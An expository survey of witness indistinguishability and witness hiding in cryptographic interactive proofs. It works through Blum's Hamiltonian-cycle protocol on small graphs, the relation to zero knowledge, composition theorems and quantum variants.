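# Witness indistinguishability and witness hiding in interactive proofs

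## Statements, witnesses and what a verifier sees

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true. Cryptographers use such proofs when the prover has a witness, which is information that would establish the claim at once, but does not want to reveal it. A witness might be a signing key or the solution to a puzzle, and many claims have more than one. A proof is witness indistinguishable if the verifier cannot tell which witness the prover used. It is witness hiding if taking part does not help the verifier compute a witness. Feige and Shamir's *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (1990) introduced both notions as weaker requirements that could often replace zero knowledge, the guarantee that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

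### Statements and witnesses

The relation R is a set of pairs (x, w) with a fast test for whether a given pair belongs to it. "Fast" and "efficient" here mean polynomial time, so the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of x. The string x is the statement, and w is a witness for it. The witness set of x consists of all strings w that pair with x in R, and the statement is true when this set is not empty.

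The standard example comes from graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once. The statement is that a graph G has such a cycle, and any such cycle is a witness. A proposed cycle is quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that any other statement with quickly checkable witnesses can be efficiently translated into a statement about Hamiltonian cycles. A protocol for Hamiltonian cycles can therefore be used to prove any of these statements.

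The complete graph on four vertices, in which an edge joins each of the six pairs, has exactly three Hamiltonian cycles if one ignores starting point and direction: 1–2–3–4–1, 1–2–4–3–1 and 1–3–2–4–1. Each uses four of the six edges and leaves out two that share no vertex. These cycles are too easy to find to be secret, but the graph is a useful example because one can write out every step by hand.

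### Proofs and arguments

The simplest way to prove x is to send the witness w, which convinces the verifier but also reveals w. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, broadened the idea of a proof by letting both parties toss coins and exchange several messages, while allowing a small chance of error. Such a system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that if x is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier always or almost always accepts. Soundness means that if x is false, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, whatever the prover does. A quantity is negligible if, for every fixed k, it eventually falls below 1/n^k, where n is the length of the statement. For example, 2^-n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not.

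In a proof, soundness holds against every prover, including one with unlimited time, while in an argument it holds only against efficient provers, so a cheating prover with enough computing power might get a false statement accepted. The honest prover needs no special power in either case. In Feige and Shamir's setting, it is an efficient machine whose only advantage is that it starts with w.

### Commitments

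Most of these protocols need a commitment scheme, the digital version of a locked box. Block (2026), in *Advanced Crypto, Lecture 13*, explains it with a sealed bid. A buyer locks a note reading "$100" in a box, hands the box to the seller, and sends the key after the auction. Binding means that the buyer cannot produce a different key that makes the note read $50, and hiding means that the seller cannot read the note before the key arrives. Hiding is defined exactly by a game in which the receiver names two messages, the committer tosses a coin to choose which one to commit to, and the receiver guesses the choice. The scheme is hiding if no efficient receiver guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

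Katz, Horvitz and colleagues (2004), in *Advanced Topics in Cryptography, Lecture 21*, give a simple commitment scheme for a single bit. The committer generates a fresh key pair for a public-key encryption scheme, encrypts the bit, and sends the public key with the ciphertext. To open the commitment, the committer reveals the bit and all the random choices used to generate the keys and encrypt the bit, and the receiver recomputes the public key and ciphertext. The committer must reveal the random choices behind the keys because a cheating committer could otherwise send a malformed public key under which the ciphertext opens to either bit.

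This scheme binds even a committer with unlimited computing power, but it hides the bit only from efficient receivers. Other schemes hide the bit from every receiver but bind only efficient committers. No scheme can fully do both, because if only one value fits the commitment, a receiver with unlimited time can search until it finds that value. In the protocol below, using the first kind of commitment gives a proof, and using the second gives an argument. Rosen (2019) explains in *Witness-Indistinguishability and SZK Arguments for NP* that a proof cannot later turn out to have been unsound, but its secrecy lasts only while the cryptography remains unbroken. An argument's secrecy can be permanent, but its soundness relies on the prover lacking the computing power to break the commitments while the protocol runs.

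### Blum's protocol on four vertices

Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, showed how a prover can demonstrate that it knows a Hamiltonian cycle without revealing the cycle. His original version uses one box for each vertex and one for each pair of vertices, so a graph with four vertices needs ten boxes. Blum and Williams (2006), in *Theoretical Cryptography, Lecture 1*, instead use a square grid under scratch-off paint, which is easier to follow. The grid is the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins i and j, and a 0 otherwise. For the complete graph on four vertices, the 16 entries are four 0s on the diagonal and twelve 1s elsewhere.

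Suppose the prover knows the cycle 1–2–3–4–1. One round goes like this.

1. The prover secretly picks a random relabelling of the vertices, one of 24. Say it sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2. The prover's cycle now reads 3–1–4–2–3.
2. The prover writes out the matrix of the relabelled graph, commits to each of the 16 entries separately, and sends the 16 commitments.
3. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, a bit b.
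4. If b = 0, the prover opens all 16 entries and reveals the relabelling, and the verifier checks that the matrix really is G under new labels. If b = 1, the prover opens only the entries on its cycle. There are eight of them, since each edge appears twice in the table, and the verifier checks that all eight are 1s and that they trace a single route through every vertex. The other eight entries stay sealed and the relabelling stays secret.

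For the last check, Blum and Williams have the verifier confirm that each row and column contains exactly two opened squares. This is enough for four vertices, but with six, two separate triangles would also pass, so the verifier has to follow the route around to confirm that it is a single cycle.

A prover that knows a Hamiltonian cycle can answer either request, so the protocol is complete. For soundness, consider a graph with no Hamiltonian cycle, such as a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 with vertex 4 attached only to vertex 1. No cycle can pass through vertex 4 because it has only one edge. A cheating prover must commit to all 16 matrix entries before it learns b. If it commits to an honest relabelling of the graph, it can answer b = 0 but has no Hamiltonian cycle to open when b = 1. If it commits to a matrix containing a made-up four-cycle, it passes when b = 1 but fails when b = 0,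 because the matrix is not a relabelling of the graph.

Katz and Malozemoff (2013) explain in *Introduction to Secure Computation, Lecture 16* why no choice of entries can pass both tests. If the prover could answer both requests from the same commitments, the 16 entries would be a relabelling of G and would also contain a Hamiltonian cycle. Undoing the relabelling would then give a Hamiltonian cycle in G, which has none. This argument relies on the binding property, which stops the prover from changing an entry after it has seen the bit. A cheating prover can therefore prepare for at most one value of b, and the coin lands on the other value half the time.

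A cheating prover can pass a single round with probability 1/2, which is too high, so the parties repeat the round with a new relabelling and new commitments each time. The verifier accepts only if every round succeeds, so a cheating prover has to guess every coin in advance. Its chance of doing so is about one in a million after 20 rounds and 2^-40, less than one in a trillion, after 40.

### Knowing a witness

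Soundness concerns only whether the statement is true, which is often not in doubt. For example, a verifier may accept that a public key has a matching secret key but still want to know whether the prover holds it. A protocol that settles this is called a proof of knowledge.

A prover knows a witness if an efficient algorithm, the knowledge extractor, can compute one by using the prover as a subroutine. Bellare and Goldreich (1992) take this definition from the work of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and refine it in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*. In Blum's protocol, the extractor receives the prover's 16 commitments, requests b = 0, and notes the relabelling. It then returns the prover to its state just after sending the commitments and requests b = 1. In the example this yields the cycle 3–1–4–2–3, and undoing the relabelling gives 1–2–3–4–1. A verifier in a live run cannot do this,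 because the prover answers only one request for each set of commitments.

Provers that succeed only some of the time complicate the definition. A prover that knows nothing still passes one round with probability 1/2, so a single round is evidence of knowledge only to the extent that the prover's chance of passing exceeds 1/2. If it passes with probability p, it must be able to answer both requests on at least a fraction 2p − 1 of its sets of commitments. At p = 3/4 that is at least half of them, so the extractor soon finds one. Bellare and Goldreich call the baseline probability the knowledge error and show that repetition reduces it. They also criticise earlier definitions for requiring too little when a prover's chance of success is small but not negligible. Feige and Shamir had largely fixed this problem by requiring that the verifier's probability of accepting exceed the extractor's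 probability of finding a witness by at most a negligible amount.

### The verifier's view

What a verifier learns is described in terms of its view, which consists of its inputs, its own random bits and the messages it has received by the end of the protocol. In a round of Blum's protocol with b = 1, the view is the graph, the coin toss, 16 commitments and eight openings.

The view includes the verifier's own random bits because the verifier can combine them with the prover's messages to learn something the messages alone would not reveal. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the statement is that a number n is composite. The verifier picks a secret number r and sends the remainder of r² on division by n, and the prover replies with a randomly chosen square root of that remainder. The exchange alone looks harmless, because anyone could fake it by choosing the root first and squaring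 it. Now let n = 15 and r = 2, so that the verifier sends 4. The square roots of 4 modulo 15 are 2, 7, 8 and 13. If the prover returns 7, the verifier can use r to compute 7 − 2 = 5 and 7 + 2 = 9, whose greatest common factors with 15 are 5 and 3. Without r it could not have factored n this way, and with r it succeeds with a chance of one half on each attempt.

A verifier may also start the protocol with prior knowledge, called its auxiliary input. This could be a record of earlier conversations with the same prover or an independent fact about the graph. It could even be a complete list of witnesses, which Katz and colleagues explicitly allow. This last case is important for witness indistinguishability.

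Comparing views means comparing probability distributions, since both parties toss coins. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives a sample from one of two distributions and has to say which one it came from. The two are computationally indistinguishable, or simply indistinguishable, if no efficient judge gains more than a negligible advantage over guessing. They are statistically indistinguishable if the same holds for a judge with unlimited time. For example, a uniformly random string of n bits is statistically indistinguishable from one whose source never produces all 0s and produces all 1s with twice the usual probability. Even unlimited time doesn't help the judge unless one of those two strings turns up. Secure encryptions of 0 and of 1 can have quite different distributions and still be computationally indistinguishable.

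A protocol is zero knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules, there is an efficient simulator that has no witness and whose output is indistinguishable from that verifier's view. Anything the verifier could compute after the conversation, it could have computed from the simulator's output instead. For Blum's protocol, the simulator guesses b before it commits. If it guesses 0, it commits to a relabelled copy of G, and if it guesses 1, it commits to a random four-cycle with 0s everywhere else. It then runs the verifier's program on those commitments. If the program's challenge matches the guess, the simulator opens the required entries. Otherwise, it rewinds the program and tries again, taking about two attempts per round on average. With the complete graph on four vertices, the fake matrix for b = 1 has 0s in four places where the real one has 1s, but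 those entries stay sealed, and the hiding property prevents any efficient judge from detecting the difference.

After all 40 rounds with the prover that holds 1–2–3–4–1, the verifier has seen a four-cycle in about 20 of them, each time under labels it could not trace back to the graph. Can it tell which of the three cycles the prover knows? Can it now write down any of them, if it could not before? The second question is trivial on four vertices, where all the cycles are easy to find, but both questions matter on a graph with thousands of vertices and several well-hidden cycles. The first concerns a verifier that may already have every cycle and is trying to learn which one the prover holds. The second concerns a verifier that has no cycle and is trying to find any.

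## Witness indistinguishability: definition and limiting cases

The formal definition of witness indistinguishability, or WI, compares two runs of the same protocol that differ only in the prover's witness.

### The definition

Feige and Shamir start from a relation R and an efficient prover P that holds a witness. The proof system (P, V) is witness indistinguishable over R if, for every verifier V′, every sufficiently long statement x, every two witnesses w₁ and w₂ for x, and every auxiliary input y, these two views are indistinguishable:

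- the view of V′, given x and y, in a run where P uses w₁
- the view of V′, given x and y, in a run where P uses w₂

The verifier V′ can be any efficient program, whether or not it follows the protocol. In Blum's protocol, for example, it might choose its request based on the commitments instead of tossing a coin. If the guarantee covers only the verifier V that follows the protocol, the protocol is honest-verifier WI. The definition assumes an honest prover, so it doesn't protect a prover that departs from the protocol, say by reusing its random choices.

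The two views must match for every statement and every pair of witnesses, so good behaviour on typical statements is not enough. *Batch Proofs are Statistically Hiding* (Bitansky, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a contrived prover that behaves well except on one chosen statement, where it also outputs the witness. If there is one such statement of each length, a test on random statements would almost never expose this prover, but it fails the definition as long as the chosen statements have at least two witnesses. Both views concern the same statement x, whereas a stricter notion, strong witness indistinguishability, also compares proofs of different statements.

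The auxiliary input y comes last in the list, so it can depend on everything before it and may consist of w₁ and w₂. WI therefore has to hold even when both witnesses are public and only the prover's choice between them is secret. WI can also be stated as a game. The verifier names a statement and two witnesses, the prover tosses a coin to choose one and runs the protocol with it, and the verifier guesses which witness the prover used. The protocol is WI if no efficient verifier guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

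The definition includes a condition on the length of x because a negligible advantage only has to be small when the statement is long. If the graph is small and the encryption keys are short, a judge could break the commitments by trial and error.

Feige and Shamir remark that their definition, unlike that of zero knowledge, involves no simulator. It compares one real conversation with another, so the view may leak any amount of information as long as the leak is the same for both witnesses.

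### Computational, statistical and perfect forms

WI has three forms, in which the two views are computationally indistinguishable, statistically indistinguishable or, in the perfect form, identically distributed. The usual measure for the statistical form is statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that any one test accepts each view. Bitansky and colleagues call a protocol ε-SWI if this distance is at most ε for every statement and every pair of witnesses. Rosen calls the statistical form witness independence. In both definitions, the verifier in the conversation is still efficient, and only the judge that examines the view afterwards has unlimited time.

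A standard protocol for square roots is perfectly witness indistinguishable. The statement is that 4 has a square root modulo 15, and the witnesses are 2, 7, 8 and 13. The prover picks a random r that shares no factor with 15 and sends r² modulo 15. The verifier asks for either r or r·w modulo 15 and checks the answer by squaring it. Suppose the prover sends 1, which means that r is 1, 4, 11 or 14 with equal probability. If the verifier asks for r, the answer does not involve w. If it asks for r·w, a prover with w = 2 answers 2, 8, 7 or 13, and a prover with w = 7 answers 7, 13, 2 or 8. With either witness, the verifier receives a uniformly random square root of 4, which carries no information about w.

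### One round on four vertices

In a round of Blum's protocol on the complete graph with four vertices, the prover makes its commitments and answers b = 0 without using its cycle, so only its answer to b = 1 could reveal the cycle.

If b = 1, the prover opens its cycle under the new labels. Of the 24 relabellings, eight send the cycle 1–2–3–4–1 to itself, eight send it to 1–2–4–3–1 and eight send it to 1–3–2–4–1. The counts are the same for the other two cycles, so the verifier sees each of the three cycles with probability 1/3, whichever one the prover holds. Every relabelling of a complete graph produces the same matrix, so even a verifier that could read the eight sealed entries would learn nothing about which cycle the prover holds. The round is therefore perfectly WI on this graph.

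On less symmetrical graphs, witness indistinguishability depends on the commitments being hiding. Suppose a graph consists of the six-vertex ring 1–2–3–4–5–6–1 and the added edges 1–3, 2–4 and 2–5. The ring is one Hamiltonian cycle, and 1–3–2–4–5–6–1 is another. A prover that uses the ring leaves out the three added edges, one of which, 2–5, joins opposite points of the ring. A prover that uses the other cycle leaves out 1–2, 3–4 and 2–5, none of which joins opposite points of that cycle. Relabelling the vertices preserves this difference, so a verifier that could read the sealed entries, 24 of the 36 in the matrix, could tell which cycle the prover used. The hiding property prevents any efficient verifier from reading them.

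A full proof must also cover a verifier that chooses b based on the commitments. The zero-knowledge simulator for Blum's protocol already handles such verifiers, and its existence is enough to establish WI.

### Zero knowledge implies witness indistinguishability

Feige and Shamir prove that every zero-knowledge protocol is witness indistinguishable (WI). Let S(x, y) be the output of the simulator for V′ on statement x and auxiliary input y.

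1. The view of V′ when P uses w₁ is indistinguishable from S(x, y), because the protocol is zero knowledge.
2. The view of V′ when P uses w₂ is indistinguishable from the same S(x, y), because the simulator has no witness and its output cannot depend on the prover's choice.
3. The two views are therefore indistinguishable from each other.

If a judge's advantage is at most ε in each of the first two comparisons, it is at most 2ε in the third, which is negligible whenever ε is. The proof requires the simulator to work for every auxiliary input y, and Katz and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of zero knowledge. A guarantee covering only verifiers with no prior information would not extend to a verifier that already has both witnesses.

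Rosen applies the theorem to Blum's protocol and concludes that every statement with quickly checkable witnesses has a WI proof if there are commitments that bind even a committer with unlimited time. Commitments that hide the bit from every receiver give statistical WI arguments instead.

The theorem can also be used to show that a protocol is not zero knowledge. Feige and Shamir discuss a protocol in which the prover sends its witness if the verifier first proves that it knows one. If the statement has only one witness, the verifier receives something it already had, and the protocol can be zero knowledge. If there are two, a verifier that has w₁ learns whether the prover is using w₁ or w₂. The protocol is then not WI, so it cannot be zero knowledge.

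### Where the definition asks for little

WI does not imply zero knowledge, most simply because some statements have only one witness. For these statements, there is no second witness to compare with the first, so every protocol satisfies the definition, even one in which the prover sends the witness in the clear.

Katz and colleagues make this precise with a one-way permutation f, a function that rearranges the strings of each length and is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given a string y, the prover claims that f⁻¹(y), the string that f maps to y, begins with 0. Without the condition on the first bit, the claim would be true of every y. The prover sends f⁻¹(y), and the verifier checks that f maps it to y and that its first bit is 0. This protocol is WI, but it is not zero knowledge, because an efficient simulator would have to invert f.

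A prover with unlimited time could also meet the definition trivially when there are many witnesses. Nassar and Ramachandran (2025), in *Quantum Statistical Witness Indistinguishability*, point out that it could ignore its own witness, search for the first valid one in alphabetical order, and send that. On the four-vertex graph, a prover holding 1–3–2–4–1 would send 1–2–3–4–1, and so would a prover holding either of the other cycles. The verifier's view would be the same in every case, and it would contain a complete witness. The definition therefore requires an efficient prover, which generally cannot carry out this search on a large graph. Zero knowledge rules out such a protocol even without this restriction, because no efficient simulator could find the witness that the prover sends.

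Whether a protocol is WI also depends on which strings count as witnesses. As Rosen notes, the same set of true statements can have many different relations. For example, if the statements are numbers that are the product of two different primes, one relation might accept only the smaller prime as a witness, while another accepts either prime. The only witness for 15 is then 3 under the first relation, but both 3 and 5 are witnesses under the second. A protocol in which the prover sends its witness is WI over the first relation, because each number has only one witness, but not over the second, because the verifier sees which prime the prover held.

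This example also shows that an efficient prover can sometimes do what the unlimited one does. A prover that holds 5 can divide 15 by it to get 3, so every prover could send the smaller prime. This protocol is WI over both relations, but it reveals the complete factorisation to the verifier. Requiring an efficient prover prevents this only when the standard witness is not easy to find from another witness.

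### A simulator with unlimited time

The definition does not use a simulator, but Rosen gives an equivalent one that does. A protocol is WI exactly when, for every efficient verifier V′, there is a simulator, possibly with unlimited running time, whose output is indistinguishable from the view of V′ whichever witness the prover uses.

The three-step proof above gives one direction, since it never assumes that the simulator is efficient. Rosen leaves the other direction as an exercise, and Nassar and Ramachandran prove it. The simulator searches for the alphabetically first witness, runs the honest prover with that witness against V′, and outputs the resulting view. Because the protocol is WI, this view is indistinguishable from the view in a run with any other witness.

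Zero knowledge and WI therefore differ in how much time the simulator may take. With WI, a verifier with unlimited time could have produced an equivalent view from the statement alone, but it could also have found a witness. WI ensures that the verifier's view reflects the statement and not the prover's choice of witness, but it does not limit how useful that view is to a verifier that could not have computed it.

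This difference also affects what researchers can prove about the statistical forms. The class NP consists of the problems whose true statements have quickly checkable witnesses. If every problem in NP had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes are all different. No similar result rules out statistical WI proofs for all of NP. Bitansky and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that such proofs do not exist, but stress that they do not take this for granted. Nassar and Ramachandran also find this plausible but note that there is no evidence for it.

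A batch proof establishes many statements with much less communication than sending all their witnesses. Bitansky and colleagues show how to turn one into a statistical WI proof of a single statement. The prover places the statement at a random position among t − 1 others whose witnesses it knows and runs the batch proof on all t. If each statement has two witnesses, recording which ones the prover used takes t bits. A batch proof of ρt bits, where ρ is well below 1, is too short to record all these choices. Building on a lemma by Dell, they show that changing the witness at the random position shifts the distribution of the proof by at most roughly √ρ. With ρ = 1/100, a judge's advantage would be at most about 1/10, up to a constant factor.

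That is far weaker than the usual negligible bound, although a larger batch can reduce it. The construction also needs a suitable list of companion statements, because a prover like the contrived one above might reveal the witness for some statements but not others. Bitansky and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that a suitable list always exists, but their proof gives no efficient way to find one, so they build the list into the honest prover in advance.

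### Quantum statistical witness indistinguishability

Researchers had already studied WI against attackers with quantum computers. In *Post-quantum Zero Knowledge in Constant Rounds*, Bitansky and Shmueli (2019) use protocols in which the honest parties exchange classical messages, but the verifier may be a quantum machine with a quantum state as auxiliary input. They note that three-message proofs that are WI against such verifiers exist if the commitments hide their contents from quantum attackers.

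In Nassar and Ramachandran's setting, the prover and verifier exchange qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, but the statement and its witnesses are still ordinary strings. The verifier's view in each round is the joint state of its private qubits and the message qubits just after the prover's message. A protocol is quantum statistically WI if it has an efficient prover and, in every round, the trace distance between the views for any two witnesses is negligible. Trace distance is the quantum version of statistical distance and measures the greatest advantage any quantum test can have in telling two states apart.

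Their main theorem is that every problem with such a proof against honest verifiers also has a three-message proof that is secure against verifiers that break the rules, and in which the honest verifier sends only random classical bits. To prove this, they adapt three transformations that Kobayashi developed for quantum zero knowledge. No one knows whether the theorem also holds for classical statistical WI.

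1. To reduce the conversation to three messages, the prover first sends all the intermediate states that the original verifier would have held. The new verifier checks either that the final state is an accepting one or that a randomly chosen step was carried out correctly.
2. To reduce the verifier's message to a single coin toss, the prover sends the private state that the verifier would have had halfway through. Depending on the coin, the verifier either runs the computation backwards to check the starting state or runs it forwards to check that it accepts.
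3. To protect against a dishonest verifier, the simulator produces an honest conversation and keeps it only if the coin in it matches the bit that the dishonest verifier would have sent.

These transformations work because they keep the honest prover efficient and do not require either party to run the simulator. Nassar and Ramachandran explain that Okamoto's techniques for classical statistical zero knowledge fail on these points. One technique produces an inefficient prover, which could satisfy WI by sending the alphabetically first witness. Another has the verifier run the simulator, which an efficient verifier generally cannot do when the simulator needs unlimited time.

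The theorem implies that every problem with a classical statistical WI proof also has a quantum one. The classical definition covers only classical verifiers, and a quantum verifier might learn more from the same prover. The proof therefore starts from the guarantee against honest verifiers, which carries over to the quantum setting, and then applies the theorem. Limits on the quantum class would thus also apply to the classical one. In particular, suppose the quantum class is closed under complement, meaning that whenever a problem has a quantum statistical WI proof, so does its complement. Then classical statistical WI proofs could not exist for all of NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapsed.

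Nassar and Ramachandran also extend the batch-proof result to quantum messages, again with an error of about √ρ. They tried to build a quantum batch proof for all of NP by having the two parties search jointly for a false statement among k. If it had worked, the WI error would have been about k^(-1/4), which is 1/10 for 10,000 statements. However, a dishonest prover can defeat the protocol by keeping private qubits entangled with the ones it sends. They leave open whether every problem in NP has a quantum statistical WI proof.

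## Why witness indistinguishability survives simultaneous runs and zero knowledge need not

Forty rounds of Blum's protocol reduce a cheating prover's chance of succeeding to 2^-40. Running them one after another takes 81 messages, even if the prover sends each answer together with the next round's commitments, while running all 40 at once would take three. Whether running them at once is safe depends on the guarantee the prover needs. Witness indistinguishability (WI) survives when an attacker runs many copies of a protocol at once, whereas zero knowledge can fail with only two.

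### Sequential, parallel and concurrent runs

In sequential composition, each run ends before the next begins. In parallel composition, every run finishes its first message before any run starts its second, and so on for later messages. In concurrent composition, the attacker chooses the order of messages across runs. *On the Concurrent Composition of Quantum Zero-Knowledge* (Ananth, Chung and La Placa, 2020) describes a prover that sends a message to one verifier and, before any reply arrives, receives messages from a second and then a third. A single adversary may control all the verifiers and use what one receives to decide what another sends.

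Feige and Shamir also consider an even more general composition, in which the runs may belong to different protocols and concern different statements, and a party may be the prover in one run and the verifier in another. They point out that nobody has to design such a mixture, because a cheating participant creates one whenever it uses one run to work out its replies in another. To define WI in this setting, they single out some provers that follow the rules and give them one of two lists of witnesses. All the other parties form a coalition, and the composition is WI if the coalition cannot tell which list these provers are using.

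### Switching one run at a time

Feige and Shamir prove that any polynomial number of WI protocols remain WI when composed. Their proof is a hybrid argument, which moves from one situation to another through a series of small changes. Suppose there are 40 runs on the same statement, with the messages in any order, and the prover uses either w₁ in all of them or w₂ in all of them. A judge examines the verifier's view and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases.

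Let H_k be the situation in which the prover uses w₂ in runs 1 to k and w₁ in the rest, and let p_k be the probability that the judge outputs 1 in H_k. In H_0 every run uses w₁, and in H_40 every run uses w₂. Then

p_40 − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_40 − p_39).

If the judge's advantage is δ, at least one of the 40 differences on the right, say p_k − p_(k−1), has size δ/40 or more. H_(k−1) and H_k differ only in the witness the prover uses in run k, so the judge has detected a change of witness in a single run.

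An attacker can exploit this against a prover that runs the protocol only once. The attacker's auxiliary input consists of w₁, w₂, the number k and whatever input the 40-run verifier had at the start.

1. The attacker starts the 40-run verifier's program.
2. It passes the messages of run k back and forth between that program and the real prover.
3. It plays the prover itself in the other 39 runs, using w₂ in the runs before k and w₁ in the runs after k.
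4. It gives the resulting view to the judge.

If the real prover holds w₁, the view has exactly the distribution of H_(k−1), and if it holds w₂, exactly that of H_k. The attacker therefore has an advantage of at least δ/40 in a single run. Since the protocol is WI, δ/40 must be negligible, and so must δ. The order of the messages makes no difference, because the attacker answers each message as it arrives and never returns the verifier's program to an earlier state.

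If no attacker has an advantage greater than 2^-80 in a single run, the advantage over 40 runs is at most 40 × 2^-80, or about 3.3 × 10^-23. For a million runs, the bound is below 10^-18. The single-run bound must hold for attackers with enough time to run the original verifier and all the other provers.

### What the proof requires

The attacker plays the honest prover 39 times, so the prover must be efficient. Without this condition the theorem is false, which can be shown by adapting an example from Goldreich and Krawczyk's *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*. They construct 2^n sets of strings for each n. An efficient algorithm given the number of a randomly chosen set has almost no chance of finding a member, and it cannot distinguish a random member from an ordinary random string. A prover with unlimited time can find and recognise members. In one protocol, the prover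 announces a random number i and reveals a secret if the verifier replies with a member of set i. In another, the verifier names any set and the prover replies with a random member of that set.

Each protocol is harmless by itself, but a verifier that runs both can get a member of set i from one and use it to obtain the secret from the other. Goldreich and Krawczyk let the secret be a bit that is hard to compute, which gives two zero-knowledge protocols whose parallel composition is not zero knowledge. If the secret is the prover's witness instead, each protocol is witness indistinguishable by itself, but their parallel composition is not.

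The attacker also needs witnesses for the 39 runs it plays, and it gets them from its auxiliary input. If WI covered only verifiers with no prior information, it would not cover this attacker. The original definition of zero knowledge had no auxiliary input, and Goldreich and Krawczyk show that it does not survive even sequential composition. In their example, the verifier sends a random string. If the string lies in a certain hidden set, the prover reveals a secret bit; otherwise it sends a member of the set. The verifier learns nothing useful from one run, but in the next it can send that member back and receive the bit. Goldreich and Oren proved that zero knowledge does survive sequential composition once the definition includes auxiliary input. The example also depends on the prover's unlimited time. *Composition of zero-knowledge proofs with efficient provers* (2010) shows that with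 efficient provers, even the original definition survives a constant number of sequential runs on the same input.

The number of runs must be polynomial because a polynomial multiple of a negligible quantity is still negligible. With 2^n runs and an advantage of 2^-n in each, the bound on the total advantage would be 1, which is trivial. The attacker also could not simulate that many runs efficiently. Feige and Shamir also fix the number of different protocols in advance, because WI applies only to sufficiently long statements and the required length can vary by protocol. In an infinite list of protocols, the nth could be insecure for statements of length n and secure for all longer ones. Every protocol on the list would be WI, but an attacker could choose an insecure one at each length.

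Finally, the honest provers must make fresh random choices in every run. A smartcard may be unable to do this if its holder can reset it. In *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP*, Kilian, Petrank and Richardson discuss protocols that remain zero knowledge when a verifier can repeatedly restart the prover with the same random choices. Blum's protocol does not, because a verifier who resets the card could get answers to both requests for the same commitments and recover the cycle, as the knowledge extractor does.

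### Two copies that reveal a discrete logarithm

Feige and Shamir show that zero knowledge can fail when proofs run in parallel, even if the prover is efficient and the definition allows auxiliary input. Their example uses discrete logarithms. The statement consists of a prime p, a base g and a number x, and the witness is an exponent w for which g^w leaves remainder x when divided by p. With p = 11, g = 2 and x = 9, the witness is 6, because 2^6 = 64 = 5 × 11 + 9, and no other exponent from 0 to 9 works. For large primes, nobody knows an efficient way to find w.

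Start with any zero-knowledge proof of knowledge of w, and call it the basic proof. The new protocol wraps it as follows.

1. The verifier guesses w at random. It sends 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. An honest verifier almost always sends 0.
2. If the verifier sent 0, the prover gives the basic proof that it knows w.
3. If the verifier sent 1, the roles are reversed, and the verifier gives the basic proof that it knows w. If the prover is convinced, it sends w to the verifier. Otherwise it stops.

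A single run is zero knowledge. If the verifier sends 0, this follows from the zero knowledge of the basic proof. If the verifier sends 1, it receives w only after proving that it already knows w, so a simulator can check that proof, use the knowledge extractor to obtain w from the verifier's program, and send w back.

Suppose a cheating verifier runs two copies at once. It sends 0 in copy A and 1 in copy B. The prover in copy A proves that it knows w, while the prover in copy B waits for the verifier to prove the same thing. The verifier forwards each message from A to B and each reply from B to A. The prover in B receives a valid proof and sends w.

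The basic proof is still a valid proof of knowledge. The extractor could obtain w by returning the cheating verifier and prover A to an earlier state and asking a different question. The verifier cannot return prover A to an earlier state in a live run, so it does not know w until prover B sends it.

This does not contradict the composition theorem. Because w is the only witness, the two copies together are still WI, even though the verifier learns all of w. If there were two witnesses, even a single run could reveal which one the prover held, so it would not be zero knowledge. The attack works for any relation that has unique, hard-to-find witnesses and a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge. It also shows that composition does not preserve witness hiding, which a single run provides.

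Feige and Shamir's example depends on the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Goldreich and Krawczyk's parallel example needs no unproven assumption, but its provers need unlimited time. Its protocols are also only computationally zero knowledge, whereas Feige and Shamir's wrapped protocol can be perfectly zero knowledge.

### Blum's protocol in three messages

One round of Blum's protocol is zero knowledge and therefore WI. By the composition theorem, 40 simultaneous rounds are also WI. On the four-vertex graph, the prover first sends 640 commitments to the entries of 40 relabelled matrices. The verifier replies with 40 random bits, and the prover answers them all in one message, opening 480 entries on average.

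Soundness still holds. For a false statement, each matrix allows a cheating prover to answer at most one of the two requests, so at most one of the 2^40 possible replies lets it pass. Katz and colleagues note that running ℓ copies of any proof in parallel reduces a soundness error of ε to ε^ℓ, but that this does not always hold for arguments.

Because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-complete, this gives a three-message WI proof for every problem in NP. Feige and Shamir state the result as a constant number of messages, assuming one-way functions exist. The exact number depends on the commitment scheme, because some schemes built from one-way functions require the receiver to send a random string first, which adds a message.

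The composition theorem also implies that this three-message proof stays witness indistinguishable when many verifiers run it concurrently, whether they are checking the same statement or different ones.

### Whether the parallel protocol is zero knowledge

The simulator for one round of Blum's protocol guesses the verifier's bit and tries again if the guess is wrong. With 40 parallel rounds, it would have to guess all 40 bits at once, which takes about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) attempts. If the verifier is honest, the simulator can choose the 40 random bits itself before preparing the commitments, so the parallel protocol is still honest-verifier zero knowledge. A dishonest verifier might compute its bits from the commitments, and then the simulator cannot choose them in advance.

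Running the rounds in small batches keeps the number of simulation attempts manageable. The simulator needs about 1,024 attempts for ten parallel rounds, so it needs about 4,096 for four batches of ten run in sequence. The soundness error is 2^-40, the same as for forty parallel rounds. The four batches take nine messages if the prover sends each set of answers together with the next set of commitments. *On the Round Complexity of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* gives the general version, in which each batch contains about log n rounds and the number of batches grows without limit, however slowly.

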